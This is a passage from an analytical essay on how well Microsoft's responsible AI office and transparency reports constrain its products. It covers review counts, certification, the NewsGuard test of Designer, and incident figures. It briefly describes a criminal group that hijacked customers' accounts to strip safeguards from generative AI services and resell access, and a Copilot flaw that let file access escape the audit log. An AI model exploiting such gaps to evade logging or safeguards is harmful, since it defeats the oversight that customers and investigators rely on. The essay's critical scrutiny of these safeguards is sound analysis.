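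As with release reviews, the figures don't measure how strict the reviewers are. An office that approved all 450 submissions unchanged would report the same total as one that rejected 100 and rewrote the rest. The accounts of the programme in the three transparency reports don't give the number of cases the office refused, delayed or changed. Microsoft said in both 2021 and 2023 that reviews had led it to decline projects, but it gave the same California police deal as its example both times. All the detailed case studies in the transparency reports are of products it released.

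### Advice before a decision

Microsoft could reasonably reply that the number of refusals would also be a poor measure, because much of a review's effect comes from advice given before a formal decision. That would fit Crampton's view that the work should start with a product's design. If a champion persuades a team to drop a bad idea, the office may never receive a submission. The traffic-stop proposal might not count as a refusal either, since the customer withdrew it.

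This is a good reason not to judge the office by refusals alone, but a weaker reason to publish no outcomes. The office could report, without identifying customers, how many projects went ahead unchanged, how many had to add safeguards or narrow their scope, and how many teams withdrew. These figures would capture some of the influence that a count of refusals misses.

The Emerging Technologies programme gives early advice, as the Sensitive Uses team was already doing in 2024, the year before the programme launched. The team was drafting what Microsoft calls "early-steer guidance" on audio systems, image editing and agents. It looks for patterns in its cases, consults researchers and product strategists, and writes recommendations for engineers. Some of these recommendations later become formal policy, and they also inform Microsoft's positions on new laws.

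This kind of advice is probably more useful to a team building an agent that controls a computer than a review of the finished product, because the design is harder to change by then. But Microsoft describes the guidance as recommendations, so a team may be free to ignore it until the office makes it a requirement.

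## How the company's reports compare with outside reporting

In July 2023, Microsoft and other leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That month, Microsoft also promised to publish an annual report on its responsible AI programme. In the first report, published in May 2024, Microsoft describes this promise as going further than the White House commitments. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* dates the second report to 20 June 2025. The third, Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, appeared on 1 September 2026.

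Microsoft writes these reports itself and chooses the case studies. The 2026 report does not mention any outside audit of its figures. Many of the figures measure activity. For example, in each of the three years, 99% of employees had completed a business ethics course that covers responsible AI, and the AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. These numbers are good evidence that Microsoft puts effort into the programme, but weak evidence that its products became safer.

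The choice of figures can also make a product look better. In the 2024 report's case study of GitHub Copilot, the team identified a risk that the tool would write code that looked valid but was wrong, and it ran tests for problems such as insecure code. Microsoft does not give the results of those tests in the case study, but cites research on 450 developers at the consulting firm Accenture, 90% of whom reported writing better code with the tool. Developers can be pleased with code that contains a security hole, so the survey does not measure the risk that the team identified.

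Microsoft is more candid in another case study in the same report. Copilot Studio lets customers build their own chatbots, and the team raised the accuracy of the chatbots' citations from 85% to 90%. Microsoft presents this as an improvement, but the published figures also mean that about one citation in ten was still wrong.

### What outsiders check

The most formal outside check is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. In early 2025 Microsoft obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and the related Copilot Chat. By September 2026 Microsoft listed nine certified products, including GitHub Copilot, the Foundry development platform and Copilot Health.

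Microsoft says the certificate confirms that an independent third party has validated how the company applies the standard's risk management framework. An auditor might check, for example, that the Copilot Health team has a procedure for testing medical answers, keeps records of the tests and acts on the results. The certificate would not mean that the auditor had tested the answers. Microsoft lists its certificates by product, so a customer could easily mistake them for safety ratings.

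Microsoft also helped develop the standard. This is not a serious objection to the certificate, because companies often help write the technical standards they later follow, and a third party still does the audit. In its post announcing the 2026 report, Microsoft calls itself one of the few companies with certification across a broad portfolio. That describes how many products the certificates cover, not how demanding the audits were.

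Outside testers look more directly at what the products do. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's description of this work does not summarise their findings. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate Copilot Health for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety, but the case study omits their ratings.

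This kind of testing can improve a product even if the results stay private, and publishing some findings about weapons could be dangerous. Publishing ratings of a health assistant's tone would carry little such risk. In 2026 Microsoft began giving 18 university laboratories unrestricted funding for research on AI safety and security. The funding should leave the researchers fairly free to choose their questions, and it may produce more public evidence.

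Microsoft has also commissioned two human rights impact assessments of AI, in 2018 and 2024, and has published an executive summary of the second, which dealt with generative AI. California now requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative models, and Microsoft has released summaries for several of its models. These documents help outsiders understand a model, but they do not record how the office reviewed it.

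### The NewsGuard test of Designer

The clearest failure rate from an outside test in the 2024 report is for Microsoft Designer, which makes images from written descriptions. Microsoft asked NewsGuard, whose journalists rate the reliability of news sources, to test whether Designer would illustrate well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. NewsGuard's prompts produced 275 images, of which 33 (12%) contained problematic content.

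Microsoft improved Designer's safeguards and retested the prompts that had caused problems. This time, it found problematic content in 3.6% of the images.

The two percentages may not be comparable, because Microsoft does not give the number of images in the second test. If 3.6% is a share of the images from the prompts that had failed, the fixes worked nearly every time. If it is a share of the original 275, about 10 of the 33 failures remained. The wording favours the first reading, but the second fits the numbers, since 10 out of 275 is 3.6%.

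Microsoft ran the second test itself, on prompts it had already seen. Its engineers could have blocked those requests without making Designer much better at refusing new ones. A fairer test would have used new prompts, preferably from NewsGuard again. Microsoft said that more work remained and announced a collaboration with Princeton researchers to measure misleading images on a larger scale.

Publishing the 12% figure still counts in the company's favour, because it let outsiders see how often the safeguards had failed. Microsoft does not mention the Office of Responsible AI in its account of the test, so it is unclear whether the office arranged the test or required the fixes.

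### Whether reviews reach the risky uses

The office constrains Microsoft only if it reviews the most dangerous uses and product teams must follow its requirements. Outsiders can judge whether this is happening only if failures become public. Microsoft's own accounts include only the weaknesses it admits, so settling any of these points also requires independent reporting.

Microsoft's 2025 report applies the Sensitive Use criteria to systems and models "developed or deployed by Microsoft", so the review may not cover what customers build on its platform. If a hospital asks Microsoft to build custom software that decides which patients to see first, the Microsoft team would have to report it. If the hospital builds the same software itself on Microsoft's platform, the office may have reviewed the platform without ever seeing the hospital's design.

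Microsoft relies mainly on contracts in the second case. Its code of conduct for AI services requires customers to use safeguards such as human oversight and access controls, and prohibits uses that harm people. These terms are sensible, but Microsoft can enforce them only if it can find out that a customer has broken them.

Some customers can also change the safeguards. According to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI Service customers could customise content filters and abuse monitoring in 2024 only for approved uses, and only "managed customers", who work directly with Microsoft's account teams, had the widest choice of settings. There are good reasons to allow this. For example, a company that moderates violent content needs a system that will process it. Account teams should also know these customers better than most, but they manage the commercial relationship with them too.

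Criminals can avoid the approval process. In a case that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused an international group of collecting customers' login details from public websites and using them to get into accounts with generative AI services. The group altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for producing harmful and illegal material. Microsoft cut off the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. In February, Microsoft named four of the main developers in an amended complaint.

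Microsoft credits its Digital Crimes Unit with discovering the activity and does not mention the office. Reviewing customers' intended uses would not have stopped the group, because it was using other people's accounts. The case is better evidence about Microsoft's security than about the office's judgement, but it also shows how much risk can arise after a review is finished.

### Whether the requirements bind

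Some evidence suggests that quality requirements can stop a release. Microsoft's marketing staff use an AI agent called Ask Microsoft to answer customers' questions about products and prices. The teams responsible for it run automated tests of whether its answers are safe and supported by source material. Microsoft says they halt deployment if the results fall short. It does not say whether this has ever happened, or whether the office set the threshold.

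Customer pressure has had a more visible effect. Microsoft 365 Copilot went through privacy, security and responsible AI reviews before its release, but administrators could not at first switch off its web searches without changing other features. Customers complained that they needed separate control over their data, and Microsoft added it in November 2024. This shows that a product can change after release without prompting from the company's internal reviewers. It is not evidence that the office failed, because the original design may have complied with every rule.

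OpenAI's models are a harder test of the office's authority because another company develops them. Microsoft says its AI Red Team tested every flagship model it added to Azure OpenAI Service in 2024. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was a further check.

The 2024 report has a short passage on working safely with OpenAI. The passage names OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, but not the joint board. The 2026 report's account of release decisions does not mention the board either. These omissions leave readers unable to tell which releases the board considered, or whether a product team could go ahead without its approval, though they do not show that the board stopped working.

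Staffing also affects how well the office can enforce its rules, since reviewers need time to examine products and follow up. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which was separate from the office. Microsoft said in its 2024 report that its responsible AI community had grown from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023.

That increase does not resolve the criticism of the layoff. The count starts after the team had gone, so it cannot be used to tell whether Microsoft had more specialists at the end of 2023 than at the beginning. Only "more than half" of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time. More than 50 Responsible AI champions joined the company's champions programme during 2023, and they may account for a good part of the growth. Champions who help colleagues alongside another job are useful, but they do not replace full-time specialists.

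Some of the new people worked full-time on red teaming, shared tools and checks before launch, so the growth was more than a change of job titles. The trend is hard to follow beyond 2023 because the 2026 report does not give a total for the community.

### Whether failures become public

Microsoft states in its 2025 report that all of its "incident-level events" in 2024 involved someone trying to misuse a product or get past its security, and that none resulted from an AI system malfunctioning or from a problem during ordinary, harmless use.

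Much depends on what Microsoft counts as an incident, which it does not define in that passage. Its specialists sort reports of possible problems and decide which need an incident response. They are likely to notice a stolen account, but they may never hear about a wrong answer that a user believes, because the user has no reason to report it.

For the 2024 elections, Microsoft instructed its generative AI tools to respond to questions about where or when to vote by referring people to an authoritative source, sending them to a search engine or declining to answer. The 2025 report describes these instructions but not how often the tools followed them, so it is unclear how many voters got a wrong answer through ordinary use rather than an attack on the system.

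In 2026, Microsoft gave more detail about reported problems. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates weaknesses in the company's products, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 21.3% of cases as disclosure of information and 13% as harm from AI. The company judged that 28% were not vulnerabilities and 7.4% were not safety harms, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%.

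If these percentages refer to the 600 cases, Microsoft dismissed or could not confirm about 240 of them and placed roughly 360 in categories that suggest a real weakness. This is one of the more informative disclosures in the three reports because it includes the outcomes of cases as well as their number. It does not show which products had the most problems, how serious they were or how long Microsoft took to fix them. The 2026 report also gives no figure for concerns raised by employees, who can report problems anonymously.

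The report describes one security flaw at greater length. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to access files without leaving the usual entry in Microsoft 365's Unified Audit Log, which records what users and administrators do. Organisations use such records to investigate leaks. If an employee copied a client list before leaving for a competitor, for example, the employer might check the log to see who had opened the file, but because of this flaw the entry could have been missing.

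Microsoft presents the episode mainly as a successful test of its security response. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, so investigators could search more than 90 million security logs for customers who might have been affected. They found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed exploitation, and the company repaired the fault. Finding nothing in a search of that scale is meaningful evidence that nobody used the flaw, but it does not prove it.

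The account is much less helpful to a customer who relied on the audit log. Microsoft does not name the researchers, date the discovery or say how long the flaw existed. It also does not say whether it told the affected customers or filled in their missing log entries. A hospital or bank might need that information to decide whether its own earlier investigation was still reliable.

Microsoft does not mention the office in this account either. The flaw may have fallen outside the office's main responsibilities, since the 2022 Standard referred teams to other company policies on security. But Copilot's users would have little reason to care which department was responsible, and outside researchers revealed the flaw.
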